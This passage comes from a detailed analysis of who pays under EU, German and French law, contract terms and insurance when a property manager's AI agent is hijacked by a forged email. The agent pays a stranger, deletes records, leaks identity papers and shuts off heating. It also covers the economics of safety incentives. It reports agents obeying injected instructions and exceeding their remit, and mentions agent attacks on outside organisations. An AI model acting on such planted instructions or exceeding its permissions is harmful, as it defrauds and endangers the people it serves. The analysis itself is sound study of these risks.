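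EU law would not allow a bank to apply such a term to consumers in full. PSD2 forbids banks to depart from its rules to the customer's disadvantage, unless the directive expressly allows it. If a payment is unauthorised and the tenant wasn't grossly negligent, the bank owes a refund whatever its terms say. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and its terms can't shift that burden to the tenant.

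A bank can still set objective and proportionate rules for protecting credentials, and a court may consider a clear breach of them when assessing gross negligence. It can also agree with business customers to exclude several of the protections, including the cap on the payer's losses. The property manager might therefore have lost its own €3,000 under such a term, which couldn't bind the tenant.

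An EU bank also couldn't follow JPMorgan, which says it blocks every outside agent. Licensed companies that start payments at a customer's request have a right to access payment accounts. The PSR text would let a bank refuse them only for objective reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, but it would give unlicensed companies no right of access. Ashurst asks whether an agent's provider needs such a licence. Even if the integrator had one, the tenant would still claim the refund from the bank, not the integrator.

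### Compensation for the leaked identity papers

People can claim compensation under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if a breach of its rules causes them damage. This includes financial loss and non-material damage such as distress. Unlike under the PLD, the tenant doesn't need a doctor's certificate to claim for distress.

The defendant's liability depends on its role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The property manager is the controller because it collected the identity papers for the tenancy and decided to use the agent. The integrator is normally the manager's processor, and the US model provider is a further processor working for the integrator. Either would become a controller if it used the papers for its own purposes, such as training a model.

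The manager is liable for damage from any processing that breaches the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it breached a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. Processors have a duty to provide appropriate security, so the tenant could also claim against the integrator. If both are responsible for the same damage, each is liable to the tenant for the full amount.

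In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about hackers who had published data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate. Even if criminals caused the leak, the controller escapes liability only if it shows that it was in no way responsible.

The manager would find this hard to prove, because it gave access to identity papers to an agent that read strangers' mail and acted on its own. The Spanish data protection authority had warned against that combination in February 2026. The GDPR also requires companies to limit the use of personal data to what is necessary, and an agent doesn't need a copy of a passport to book a heating repair.

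The tenant has to prove the damage. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself give a right to compensation, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. A well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage. A purely hypothetical risk doesn't, such as when a document went to the wrong person, who returned it unread. The tenant's fear has a firmer basis, because the papers went to a criminal who had asked for them.

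But awards may be small. In November 2024, after outsiders had collected data on Facebook users, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that loss of control over one's data is damage in itself and suggested that €100 could be appropriate. Identity papers are more sensitive than the phone numbers and profile details in that case, so the tenant could ask for more. They could also claim the cost of replacing the papers, and later losses if the fraudster used them to take out a loan.

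Article 82 might also cover the €3,000 if the bank refuses a refund. The GDPR covers financial loss even without damage to property, and its recitals list fraud and financial loss among the possible consequences of unsafe processing. The tenant would argue that the manager's agent handled their account details without adequate security. The manager would reply that a bad payment decision caused the loss and that no one had obtained the account details. The tenant's argument is untested for agents, but it is attractive because the manager would have to prove that its security was appropriate.

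### The manager's claim for its business records

The manager's main claim for the €20,000 is against the integrator for breach of contract. The outcome depends on what the integrator promised and how far its terms limit its liability.

German courts treat a contract for software used over the internet mainly as a rental. Like a landlord, the software company is therefore liable for defects that existed when the contract was signed, even if it wasn't at fault. If, from the first day, the agent could permanently delete a whole file store on a stranger's orders, the manager would have a strong claim. But standard terms usually exclude this no-fault liability, and the courts accept that. The manager would then rely on the ordinary rule, under which the integrator has to show that it wasn't at fault for the breach.

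In France, the manager could also argue that the integrator gave poor advice. French courts expect IT suppliers to inform and advise customers who lack technical expertise, so an integrator that knew about prompt injection should have warned the manager about it. Compensation is normally limited to losses that were foreseeable when the parties signed the contract, and losing records is foreseeable when software is given the power to delete them.

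The bigger obstacle is likely to be a cap on liability. Suppose the manager pays €200 a month and the terms limit compensation to one year's fees. The manager could then recover at most €2,400 and would bear the other €17,600 of its loss. German law restricts such terms even between businesses. A company can't use standard terms to cap its liability for gross negligence. If it was only slightly negligent but breached a duty essential to the contract, it can limit compensation to typical, foreseeable loss, which may be far more than a year's fees. In France, a clause has no effect if it deprives the company's essential obligation of its substance.

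German courts also expect businesses to back up their data, and reduce compensation if they don't. If a backup would have cut the restoration cost from €20,000 to €1,000, the manager might recover little more than €1,000, although a court could still put part of the blame on the integrator.

### Fault claims against the manager in Germany and France

The tenant may also want to sue the manager for the €3,000. If they have no contract with each other, the law on such a claim differs between the two largest EU countries.

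| Question | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| What care must the defendant take? | The care reasonably expected in that line of business | The care of a reasonable person in the same situation |
| Who proves fault without a contract? | The injured person | The injured person |
| Who proves fault under a contract? | The defendant must disprove it once a breach is established | It depends on whether the defendant promised a result or only reasonable efforts |
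| Can someone recover lost money alone without a contract? | Usually not | Yes, if the loss is certain and results directly from the fault |

In Germany, negligence outside a contract generally leads to compensation only if it injures a protected interest, such as health, freedom or property. Purely financial loss doesn't qualify unless the defendant broke a law intended to protect people like the claimant, or deliberately caused harm in a way that offends basic standards of decency. Neither exception obviously fits a careless property manager.

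The tenancy agreement solves this problem for the tenant. Under German contract law, a landlord must take reasonable care of the tenant's interests, and compensation for a breach can include lost money. If the manager works for the building's owner, the agreement is with the owner, who is liable for the manager's carelessness. A flatmate whose money the agent sent away would be in a weaker position if they weren't a party to the agreement.

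French law doesn't exclude lost money in this way, so the flatmate could claim €3,000 from the manager for negligence. If the tenancy agreement is with the manager, the tenant would have to claim under it, because French law doesn't let a party to a contract claim for negligence instead.

French law also allows a claim against the integrator. France's highest civil court held in 2006, and again in 2020, that an outsider to a contract can claim compensation if a breach of it harms them. The tenant could therefore rely on the integrator's breach of its contract with the manager. In 2024, however, the court's commercial chamber decided that the defendant can rely on the contract's liability limits against the outsider. The integrator might try to use the €2,400 cap against the tenant too, though it can't do so in a claim under the PLD.

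Neither Germany nor France has a general rule that makes a company liable for whatever its AI agent does. German law makes companies liable for people who help them perform a contract, but lawyers disagree about whether this rule extends to software. French law makes whoever controls a thing strictly liable for the harm it causes, but whether software counts as a thing is unsettled. The tenant would be safer basing the claim on the manager's own decisions.

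### Is it negligent to connect an agent to strangers' mail?

By 2027, a careful business should know that attackers can manipulate an agent through emails. Public authorities in the UK and Spain had warned about this by early 2026, so the manager couldn't credibly claim the problem was unknown.

The manager could say that it isn't a security company. It bought an agent that the integrator advertised for reading repair quotes, and it couldn't test the model or see the tool executor's code. A business may generally rely on a specialist supplier unless it has reason to doubt the product. Calling the manager negligent for connecting the mailbox would be harsh, since the product was meant to be used that way.

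The manager is more likely to be liable for its other decisions. It gave the agent access to identity papers that the agent rarely needed. If the product offered payment confirmation and the manager switched it off to save time, a court would probably also find that negligent. If the product had no such option, the integrator is mainly at fault, unless the manager knew that the agent could pay anyone without asking.

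An acceptable decision to leave the agent running unchanged can also become careless once the manager knows the risk, either because the integrator has warned its customers about forged quotes or because the manager's logs already show failed attempts to pay strangers.

The attacker's crime wouldn't normally excuse the manager, because these precautions are meant to stop criminals. But the tenant has to show that the missing precaution would have made a difference. A manager that asked a tired employee to confirm every payment might argue that the employee would have approved this one too.

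### Can a company blame its AI?

German courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems produce. In June 2026, a Munich court treated AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The court denied the summaries the protection that ordinary search results have (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*). Google said it would appeal.

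German courts had already ruled against companies over false software-generated statements before the judgment that Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) calls ground-breaking. In 2024, a court in Kiel held a business information service responsible for a false entry that its software had generated without human involvement. In 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot, Grok.

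These rulings would help the tenant if the manager or the integrator argued that the agent had acted and they hadn't. That defence would be unpersuasive, because a company that sets up a system to act for it has to accept the system's actions as its own.

Going from false statements to manipulated actions is still a large step. Google designed, ran and published its summaries, while the manager used an agent that another company had built on a third company's model. As far as the reports show, no outsider had tricked Google's system into making the false claims. Attributing a statement to a company also doesn't establish that the company was at fault. A court can order a company to stop spreading a falsehood without finding that the company was careless, but the tenant's negligence claim for €3,000 requires carelessness.

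Attribution can even hurt the tenant. If a company must accept its agent's actions as its own, a bank may argue that a customer must too, and that the tenant therefore authorised the payment. The better answer is that responsibility for a harmful act is separate from consent to a payment. Under PSD2, the test is whether the payer agreed to the specific transaction, and someone can be responsible for an agent without having agreed to everything it does.

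### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive to make fault claims over AI easier to prove, mainly through two measures on evidence. It would have kept the basic requirement of fault and each country's rules on which losses can be compensated.

Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing harm. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. Courts could also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do. The claimant would first have had to prove the fault, show that it probably influenced the system's output, and prove that the output caused the damage. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the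 causal link excessively difficult to prove.

Both companies and individuals could have used these rules, which weren't limited to damage to property or private data. They would have complemented the PLD where it gives no claim. But they would have done little for the tenant. The agent isn't high-risk, so the disclosure rule wouldn't have applied, and the logs would probably show how the forged quote led to the payment. A German claimant without a contract still couldn't have recovered lost money in an ordinary negligence claim.

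The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

### The debate of October 2026

The attacks by AI agents on Hugging Face and other organisations in the summer of 2026 revived the question. On 22 October, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about it in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covers testing and development.

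Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the 2026 changes to the AI Act, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in that Act, parts of which don't yet apply. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had repeatedly taken the same position at a summit in Dublin the week before, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss is among the members who see gaps in the law. Voss is also centre-right, so the disagreement doesn't run strictly along party lines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

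Kokalari's argument is somewhat convincing on prevention, because rules that haven't started to apply are hard to judge. It is less convincing on compensation, because the AI Act gives the tenant no claim for damages.

Van Sparrentak's comparison is only partly right, because under the PLD the maker of an agent that ruins furniture is already liable in much the same way as the maker of an exploding charger. The PLD does not cover lost money, companies' losses, or harm from systems that nobody has yet put on the market or into service. Reviving the 2022 proposal would make some of those claims easier to prove, but the proposal left national law to decide whether anyone owes compensation for lost money. To guarantee that the tenant gets the €3,000 back in every member state, the EU would have to make someone liable for that loss.

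## How the loss is divided among the companies afterwards

A company that pays the tenant the €9,600 covered by the PLD will usually try to recover part of it from the other companies behind the agent. Whether it succeeds depends less on the PLD than on national law and the model provider's standard terms, which a small integrator can rarely negotiate.

### From joint liability to recourse

The PLD determines what the tenant can collect, but not how the companies share the cost. Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. The tenant can claim the whole €9,600 from any one of them, or parts of it from several. If one company can't pay, the other liable companies bear the loss instead of the tenant.

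Article 14 gives a company that has compensated the tenant a right of recourse against the others. The PLD leaves the size of each company's share to national law. Germany's product liability act of 1989, for example, based the shares mainly on how far each company had caused the damage.

This right exists only against a company that is itself liable under the PLD. On the known facts, the US model provider probably isn't liable, because its model was imperfect rather than defective and the missing frost rule was the integrator's mistake. The integrator would then bear the full €9,600, unless it could show that the US company had broken their contract.

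Suppose instead that the US company had diverted the agent's requests to a much weaker model without telling the integrator. A court finds that the weaker model was defective and that it and the missing frost rule together caused the damage. It assigns 40% of the loss to the US company and 60% to the integrator. The integrator, which has already paid the tenant €9,600, recovers €3,840 from the US company and bears the remaining €5,760.

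The integrator may find the model's defect harder to prove than the tenant would, because it is uncertain whether a company seeking recourse can use the PLD's disclosure duties and presumptions. These are for people claiming compensation for damage from a defective product. Article 5 also allows claims by anyone who has taken over the injured person's rights. In a country where payment transfers the tenant's claim to the integrator, the integrator could argue that the presumptions transfer too. The US company would reply that those rules are meant to protect natural persons, not software companies suing each other.

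### The manager's share

The property manager isn't liable under the PLD merely for using the agent, so the integrator has no claim against it under Article 14. But the PLD doesn't affect national rules on contribution. If the manager is also liable to the tenant for the furniture, under the tenancy agreement or in negligence, the integrator can generally ask it to contribute.

Suppose the agent came with a confirmation step for heating changes, and the manager had switched it off. If a court put a quarter of the blame on the manager, the manager would have to pay €2,400. The integrator would have a much weaker case against the manager if the manager had only connected the mailbox, because the integrator advertised the agent for reading quotes. In principle, the integrator could recover everything from the attacker if the attacker were found.

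The GDPR has a separate rule for the leaked identity papers. A controller or processor that has compensated the tenant in full can recover from the others the part of the compensation that matches their responsibility.

### What a contract can change

Article 15 prevents a contract from limiting or excluding liability "in relation to the injured person", but the companies can still shift the loss among themselves by contract. If the integrator's contract validly caps the US company's liability at €2,000, the integrator recovers €2,000 instead of €3,840 and bears the remaining €7,600. The tenant still receives €9,600.

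The PLD has one special rule on such agreements, and it doesn't help a small integrator. Under Article 12, a manufacturer has no recourse against the maker of a defective software component if two conditions are met:

- The component's maker was a microenterprise or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market.
- The manufacturer agreed in the contract to waive recourse.

In EU law, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, and companies linked to it count towards those limits. A large US model provider far exceeds them. The integrator's own size does not matter, because the rule protects only companies that supply components. The rule could even cost the integrator money. If the integrator had bought a faulty heating connector from a five-person company and waived recourse, it would bear the whole loss from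 that fault.

A court would probably uphold a cap on a large supplier's liability to an integrator, unless national rules on unfair terms or gross negligence prevented it. Article 15 protects only the injured person, and Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, which generally lets companies limit their liability to each other. An integrator could argue that, because the EU provided for waivers only in favour of small suppliers, a waiver or cap in favour of a large one must be invalid. This argument has some logic, since the special rule would otherwise seem unnecessary.

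### The terms integrators accept

The €2,000 cap is invented, but model providers use similar caps. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An integrator that spends about €167 a month on the model would have a cap of roughly €2,000. The clause expressly covers strict product liability and also protects Anthropic's affiliates, so the integrator couldn't avoid it by claiming from the US parent company. The terms also exclude indirect losses, including lost data. An integrator that had to compensate the manager for its €20,000 of business records would therefore find it hard to pass any of that cost on to the model provider.

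A cap based on fees doesn't grow with the number of people harmed. Suppose the forged quote reaches 100 flats and causes the same damage in each. The integrator owes €960,000, of which the model provider's 40% share is €384,000. If the integrator paid €30,000 in model fees over the past year, it recovers only €30,000 and bears the other €930,000.

For pre-release features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability further, to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less.

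The terms also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other side. Anthropic promises to cover claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property, but this doesn't include claims over burst pipes. The customer must cover claims against Anthropic "related to" the customer's inputs, and the cap doesn't apply to this promise.

A forged quote is arguably an input, because the integrator's software submitted it to the model, even though a stranger wrote it. If the tenant sued Anthropic, Anthropic could therefore ask the integrator to pay. The integrator would answer that the tenant is complaining about a defective model, not about the contents of an email. It could also rely on an exception for claims that arise from Anthropic's own breach of the law or the contract. A provider that concealed a switch to a weaker model might have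 breached its duty under the AI Act to inform integrators, in which case the exception would apply. The exception is less useful if the model was simply defective, because strict liability doesn't require the provider to have broken any rule.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement had a broader indemnity, which required customers to cover claims related to their own applications. An agent built on OpenAI's model is such an application. The indemnity could therefore reverse which company can recover money from the other. If the tenant collected €9,600 from OpenAI, a court dividing the loss by responsibility would let OpenAI recover €5,760 from the integrator. Under the indemnity, OpenAI could demand the full €9,600 plus its legal costs.

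That agreement also limited OpenAI's total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months but, unlike Anthropic's terms, made an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a page from a service that monitors companies' terms, reports that the January 2026 version kept this exception and still left indemnities uncapped. The one useful promise to integrators in the 2025 agreement was that the service would conform to its documentation in all material respects. An integrator could rely on this if OpenAI had documented one model and supplied another, although the cap would still apply unless OpenAI had acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

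Large buyers can get better terms. In the version of the agreement approved for US government agencies in April 2026, OpenAI dropped the customer's duty to indemnify it and removed the cap on its own liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Bargaining power is only part of the explanation, because US law generally forbids federal agencies to accept open-ended indemnities. An integrator that clicks "I agree" on a website doesn't have that legal protection or the same bargaining power.

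Some providers' terms now mention agents explicitly. ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud changed its terms in October 2026 so that the customer's indemnity also covers breaches involving AI agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions of agents that OpenAI itself supplies, for appropriate oversight and for transactions made on the customers' behalf. The clause makes no exception for an agent that an outsider has manipulated. It could matter a great deal to a business that loses money, but it couldn't reduce a tenant's claim under the PLD for ruined furniture.

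Companies that write connectors for a model provider's product may face similar terms. Mistral AI's *Connectors terms* require them to cover third parties' claims arising from their connectors, while Mistral limits its own liability to €100.

Even a valid recourse claim may not be worth pursuing. Anthropic sends disputes with European customers to a single arbitrator in Dublin, under Irish law. A German integrator therefore usually couldn't rely on Germany's strict rules on liability caps in standard terms, and arbitration could easily cost more than the €3,840 at stake. Arbitration would make more sense after an attack on 100 flats, but the cap would then reduce the recovery most.

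Model providers have a reason to settle these questions by contract while the law is unclear. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is legally unsettled. The lawsuit in the title concerns attacks by OpenAI's agents on outsiders. Terms of service don't bind such outsiders or the tenant.

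### If the integrator is insolvent

An attack on many flats could bankrupt a small integrator before it has paid the tenant. Suppose its creditors then receive 5% of what it owes them.

If the model was defective and the US company can't attribute the defect to the integrator's design, the tenant can claim the full €9,600 from the US company. The company can't limit the claim to its 40% share, which matters only between the companies, or to the €2,000 cap. It can then claim the integrator's 60% share (€5,760) from the insolvent estate, but it receives only €288 and so bears €9,312 of the loss.

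The tenant can make the same claim against the US company's importer or authorised representative in the EU, if it has one. A European subsidiary might count as the importer if it sells access to the model, as Anthropic Ireland, Limited does for Anthropic's business customers in the European Economic Area. An authorised representative that has to pay can claim the money back from the US company, so it should make sure before taking on the role that the company will reimburse it.

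If the model wasn't defective, neither the US company nor its representative is liable. The tenant becomes one of the integrator's many creditors and receives €480, unless the integrator was insured. French law lets injured people claim directly from the liable company's insurer, and German law gives them priority over other creditors in the insurance payout. Article 8 of the PLD also allows but doesn't require member states to compensate people in this position through a scheme, preferably one without public funding.

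The table leaves out legal costs and insurance.

| Situation | Tenant receives | Integrator bears | Model provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator pays and recovers 40% | €9,600 | €5,760 | €3,840 |
| Integrator pays, and a €2,000 cap applies | €9,600 | €7,600 | €2,000 |
| Model provider pays and enforces a full indemnity | €9,600 | €9,600 | €0 |
| Integrator insolvent, model defective | €9,600 | €288 | €9,312 |
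| Integrator insolvent, model not defective | €480 | €480 | €0 |

### Whether insurance covers the loss

The PLD doesn't require manufacturers to have insurance. If the integrator has liability cover with a deductible of €2,500, its insurer pays €7,100 of the tenant's claim and normally takes over the integrator's right of recourse up to that amount. The insurer is then bound by the same €2,000 cap.

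Insurers therefore have an interest in what their customers sign. Zurich's *AI poses new challenge for product liability* (2026) advises companies to pay special attention to hold-harmless and recovery clauses in contracts with AI suppliers. A hold-harmless clause is a form of indemnity, and it can leave the integrator partly uninsured because liability policies commonly exclude obligations that a company has only because of a contract. If the integrator's legal share is €5,760 but an indemnity makes it pay €9,600, the insurer may refuse to cover the €3,840 difference.

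The type of policy matters too, because a cyberattack physically damaged the tenant's furniture. General liability policies cover property damage, but many exclude losses from cyberattacks. Cyber policies typically pay for restoring data and responding to a leak, and many exclude property damage. An integrator with both kinds of policy could still be uninsured for the damage from the burst pipes. A cyber policy is much more likely to cover the manager's €20,000 of lost records, so the manager may recover more from its own insurer than from a contract claim against the integrator.

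AI exclusions add to the problem. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. European insurers often use their own wordings, so an integrator in the EU has to check whether its own policy excludes AI. A broad exclusion would probably apply to the tenant's case, because a language model generated the command that switched off the heating.

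Some insurers sell dedicated cover for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for businesses facing claims over errors by their AI tools. It was designed to pay if a tool performed worse than Armilla had expected from an initial assessment. Losses from prompt injection may not meet that condition. If tests show that one attack in a thousand succeeds, and the same proportion succeeds in actual use, the agent has performed as expected, so the condition is not met even though the tenant's furniture is ruined.

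Zurich advises companies to find out where their products contain AI, how suppliers designed, trained and tested it, and which guardrails protect consumers. It does not make this a condition of cover. But cyber insurers already commonly ask about backups and multi-factor authentication before they issue a policy, and an integrator should expect similar questions about its agent's permissions, confirmation steps and logs. It can lose its cover if it answers wrongly. For example, the insurer may refuse to pay if the integrator declares that a person confirms every risky action but the agent can switch off a boiler on its own.

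Zurich also expects AI claims to be more complex and more expensive to defend, partly because of the PLD's disclosure rules. Experts and lawyers could cost more than the €9,600 in dispute, and some policies count defence costs towards the maximum payout. If such a policy had a limit of €1 million a year, paying €9,600 for each of 100 flats would leave €40,000 to defend all the claims.

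## How each allocation affects spending on safety

A company that expects to pay for damage from burst pipes has a reason to prevent them. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the harm the company would have to pay for and what it can do about the risk. Economists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly in relation to traffic accidents and defective products.

### When a precaution pays for itself

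*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the standard model. Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. Under strict liability, the company pays h whenever it causes an accident, so its expected cost is the same sum. It therefore takes a precaution whenever the precaution costs less than the expected liability it avoids.

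Under a negligence rule, the court sets a standard of care, and a company that meets it pays nothing. If the court sets the standard at the best level of precaution, the company spends just enough to meet it. Both rules then lead to the same precautions, but under negligence the court also has to work out the right precaution and check whether the company took it. The court can't include anything in the standard that it can't observe, such as how carefully the integrator retested its agent after a change of model.

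Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the rules also differ in how much risky activity they allow. Under negligence, careful drivers aren't liable however far they drive, so people drive too much. Under strict liability, even careful drivers are liable for the accidents they cause, which gives them a reason to consider the risk of each extra journey. An integrator's risky activity is selling agents and connecting them to boilers and bank accounts. No model stops every attack, and an integrator liable only for carelessness could ignore the attacks that succeed despite reasonable care.

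Liability would be less necessary if buyers could see how safe each product is. In Shavell's example, diners who know the risk of food poisoning at each restaurant avoid the dirty ones. But if they know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for better hygiene, so it has no reason to pay for it. A property manager can't easily tell how often a particular agent obeys forged mail, and the tenant didn't choose the agent at all.

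### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) developed this into a test for courts. The judge decides only which party was best placed to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost, not whether it was worth it. This is attractive for new technology because a judge may not know what a good injection filter should cost, but can tell that the integrator knows more about it than the tenant.

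As Shavell points out, the idea of holding the least-cost avoider liable assumes that one party can prevent the accident alone. Precautions against prompt injection only reduce the risk, so it may be worth taking several.

Suppose that, without precautions, attacks on one agent product cause €1,000,000 of harm a year. All the figures in this example are invented:

- The model provider can harden the model for €300,000 a year. Ten similar products share the cost, so it comes to €30,000 each, and the harm falls by half.
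- The integrator can build in permission limits for €100,000, which remove 70% of the harm.
- The deployers can check the agent's actions for €50,000, which halves the harm.

Each precaution reduces the harm that the others leave. If all three companies act, €1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = €75,000 remains.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost | Companies' cost if they pay for 40% of the harm |
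|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €400,000 |
| Model provider | €30,000 | €500,000 | €530,000 | €230,000 |
| Integrator | €100,000 | €300,000 | €400,000 | €220,000 |
| Deployer | €50,000 | €500,000 | €550,000 | €250,000 |
| Model provider and integrator | €130,000 | €150,000 | €280,000 | €190,000 |
| Model provider and deployer | €80,000 | €250,000 | €330,000 | €180,000 |
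| Integrator and deployer | €150,000 | €150,000 | €300,000 | €210,000 |
| All three | €180,000 | €75,000 | €255,000 | €210,000 |

If only one company could take precautions, it should be the integrator, even though its precaution is the most expensive. But if the law made only the integrator responsible and the others did nothing, the total cost would be €145,000 higher than if all three acted.

The advantage of using all three depends on the assumption that their effects multiply. If the hardened model and the permission limits stop the same attacks, the second adds less protection. Researchers have mostly tested such defences separately, so the real figures could be quite different.

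### When several companies share the liability

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to agents and argues that if several parties can each reduce the harm, a party with no exposure to liability will invest too little in safety.

Giving every party a share doesn't fully solve this. Shavell shows that under strict liability, companies acting independently take the right amount of care only if each faces the whole loss, which is impossible if they split one loss between them. Suppose each company in the example bears a third of all the harm. The deployer's check costs €50,000 and, once the other two have taken their precautions, prevents another €75,000 of harm. The deployer won't pay for the check because it saves only €25,000 by doing so.

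Negligence works better here in theory. If the other two have met their standards, a deployer that skips the check bears the remaining loss alone. Even if it pays only for the accidents that the check would have prevented, it faces €75,000 of liability, so it will spend the €50,000 on the check. Companies can also solve the problem by cooperating. For example, an integrator could give a discount to property managers that carry out the checks.

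### When companies pay for only part of the harm

The calculations so far assume that the companies pay for all the harm. In the tenant's case, the PLD covers about 29% of the losses that have a price, and other claims may cover some of the rest. The last column of the table assumes that victims can claim compensation for 40% of the harm.

Once the model provider and the integrator have acted, the deployer's check still prevents €75,000 of harm but saves the companies only €30,000 of liability. The check costs €50,000, so they drop it, regardless of which company would have paid for it. That saves them €20,000 but raises the total cost by €25,000. A negligence rule doesn't make the check worthwhile for them if the deployer pays only for accidents that the check would have prevented.

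A company that could choose among all three precautions from the start would prevent even less harm. It would combine the hardened model with the deployer's check, for €180,000, and leave out the permission limits, the most effective precaution. The injured people would then suffer €250,000 of harm a year and receive €100,000 in compensation. In this example, companies have a reason to take all three precautions only if at least two-thirds of the harm is compensable. Making more kinds of loss compensable could therefore improve safety more than moving liability from one company to another.

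Legal costs further reduce the incentive to spend on safety. Shavell cites estimates that these costs equal or exceed the amount injured people receive. A tenant won't sue over €600 of lost photos if the case costs €1,000, even if the threat of a claim would have persuaded the integrator to add a cheap recovery period.

Fines can close part of the gap, and Shavell recommends adding them where damages alone would give companies too little reason to take care. In the example, an expected fine of just over €20,000 a year for omitting the check would make the check worthwhile. The CRA provides for fines against manufacturers, but not against a deployer that only uses an ordinary agent.

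### Whether the companies can undo the law's choice

If companies can bargain freely, they may shift the cost of liability among themselves through prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety work and compete for customers.

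In the basic version, only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider still invests in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model. But it receives only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. The firms tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over its competitors.

Tsoy then considers the case where the provider is liable too. If the law only divides the existing liability differently, safety investment and profits don't change, because the provider raises its fees to cover what it expects to pay. If the law adds new liability, investment may rise because preventing accidents saves more money, or fall because the product is less profitable.

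Liability for accidents that nobody can prevent can reduce spending on preventing those that companies can prevent. In the model, investment in safety training rises with (1 − a − w) × b, where b is the accident costs that training can reduce, a is the firm's other costs, including accidents that training can't prevent, and w is the cost of running the AI model. All are fractions of the highest price a customer would pay. The provider's new liability adds to both a and b. If a + w is 0.5 and b is 0.1, the product is 0.05. New liability that adds 0.02 to a and 0.05 to b raises the product to 0.072. If it instead adds 0.10 to a and 0.01 to b, the product falls to 0.044.

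The finding that the division of liability makes no difference holds only if the provider and each firm negotiate both the fee and the firm's own safety work. Small integrators rarely do this, and those that click "I agree" accept fixed terms. The model also leaves out bankruptcy and covers frequent, minor errors rather than catastrophes. If terms are fixed and some companies can't pay, it matters a good deal whom the law makes liable.

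Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, warn that a weak safety standard can make the final product less safe if it applies only to the firms adapting a model. The model's developer knows that the firms must meet the standard anyway, so it does less to make the model safe. In one numerical example with three such firms, two of the products became less safe than without regulation. Suitable standards for both the developer and the firms avoided this and could benefit all of them.

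Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. Neither model has been tested on real AI companies, so the effect is possible but not established.

### Liability on one company or on all

The three companies differ in what they control, what they know, what they can pay and how well they can bargain.

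| | Model provider | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Can retrain the model, but doesn't choose the tools | Chooses the model, tools and built-in limits | Chooses which accounts to connect and who oversees the agent |
| Information | Knows the model's test results, but often not its use | Knows the product, but depends on the provider for details of the model | Knows its own data and staff, but little about the code |
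| Ability to pay | Usually high | Often low | Varies |
| Bargaining power | High | Low towards the provider, higher towards small customers | Usually low |

#### The model provider alone

Holding the model provider liable would give the richest company a strong reason to harden the model, and every product built on it would benefit. In the example, though, the total cost would be €530,000 if nobody else acts. The provider could require integrators to build in permission limits as a condition of access, but it would have to check thousands of products.

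Shavell supports making one company liable for another's accidents if it can influence the other's conduct and the other can't pay for the harm. A large contractor, for example, can require a small subcontractor to use a safety device. It makes less sense to hold a homeowner liable for an accident caused by a parcel delivery driver, because the homeowner has little influence over the driver. A model provider is closer to the contractor if it supervises how integrators use its model, and closer to the homeowner if it only sells access online.

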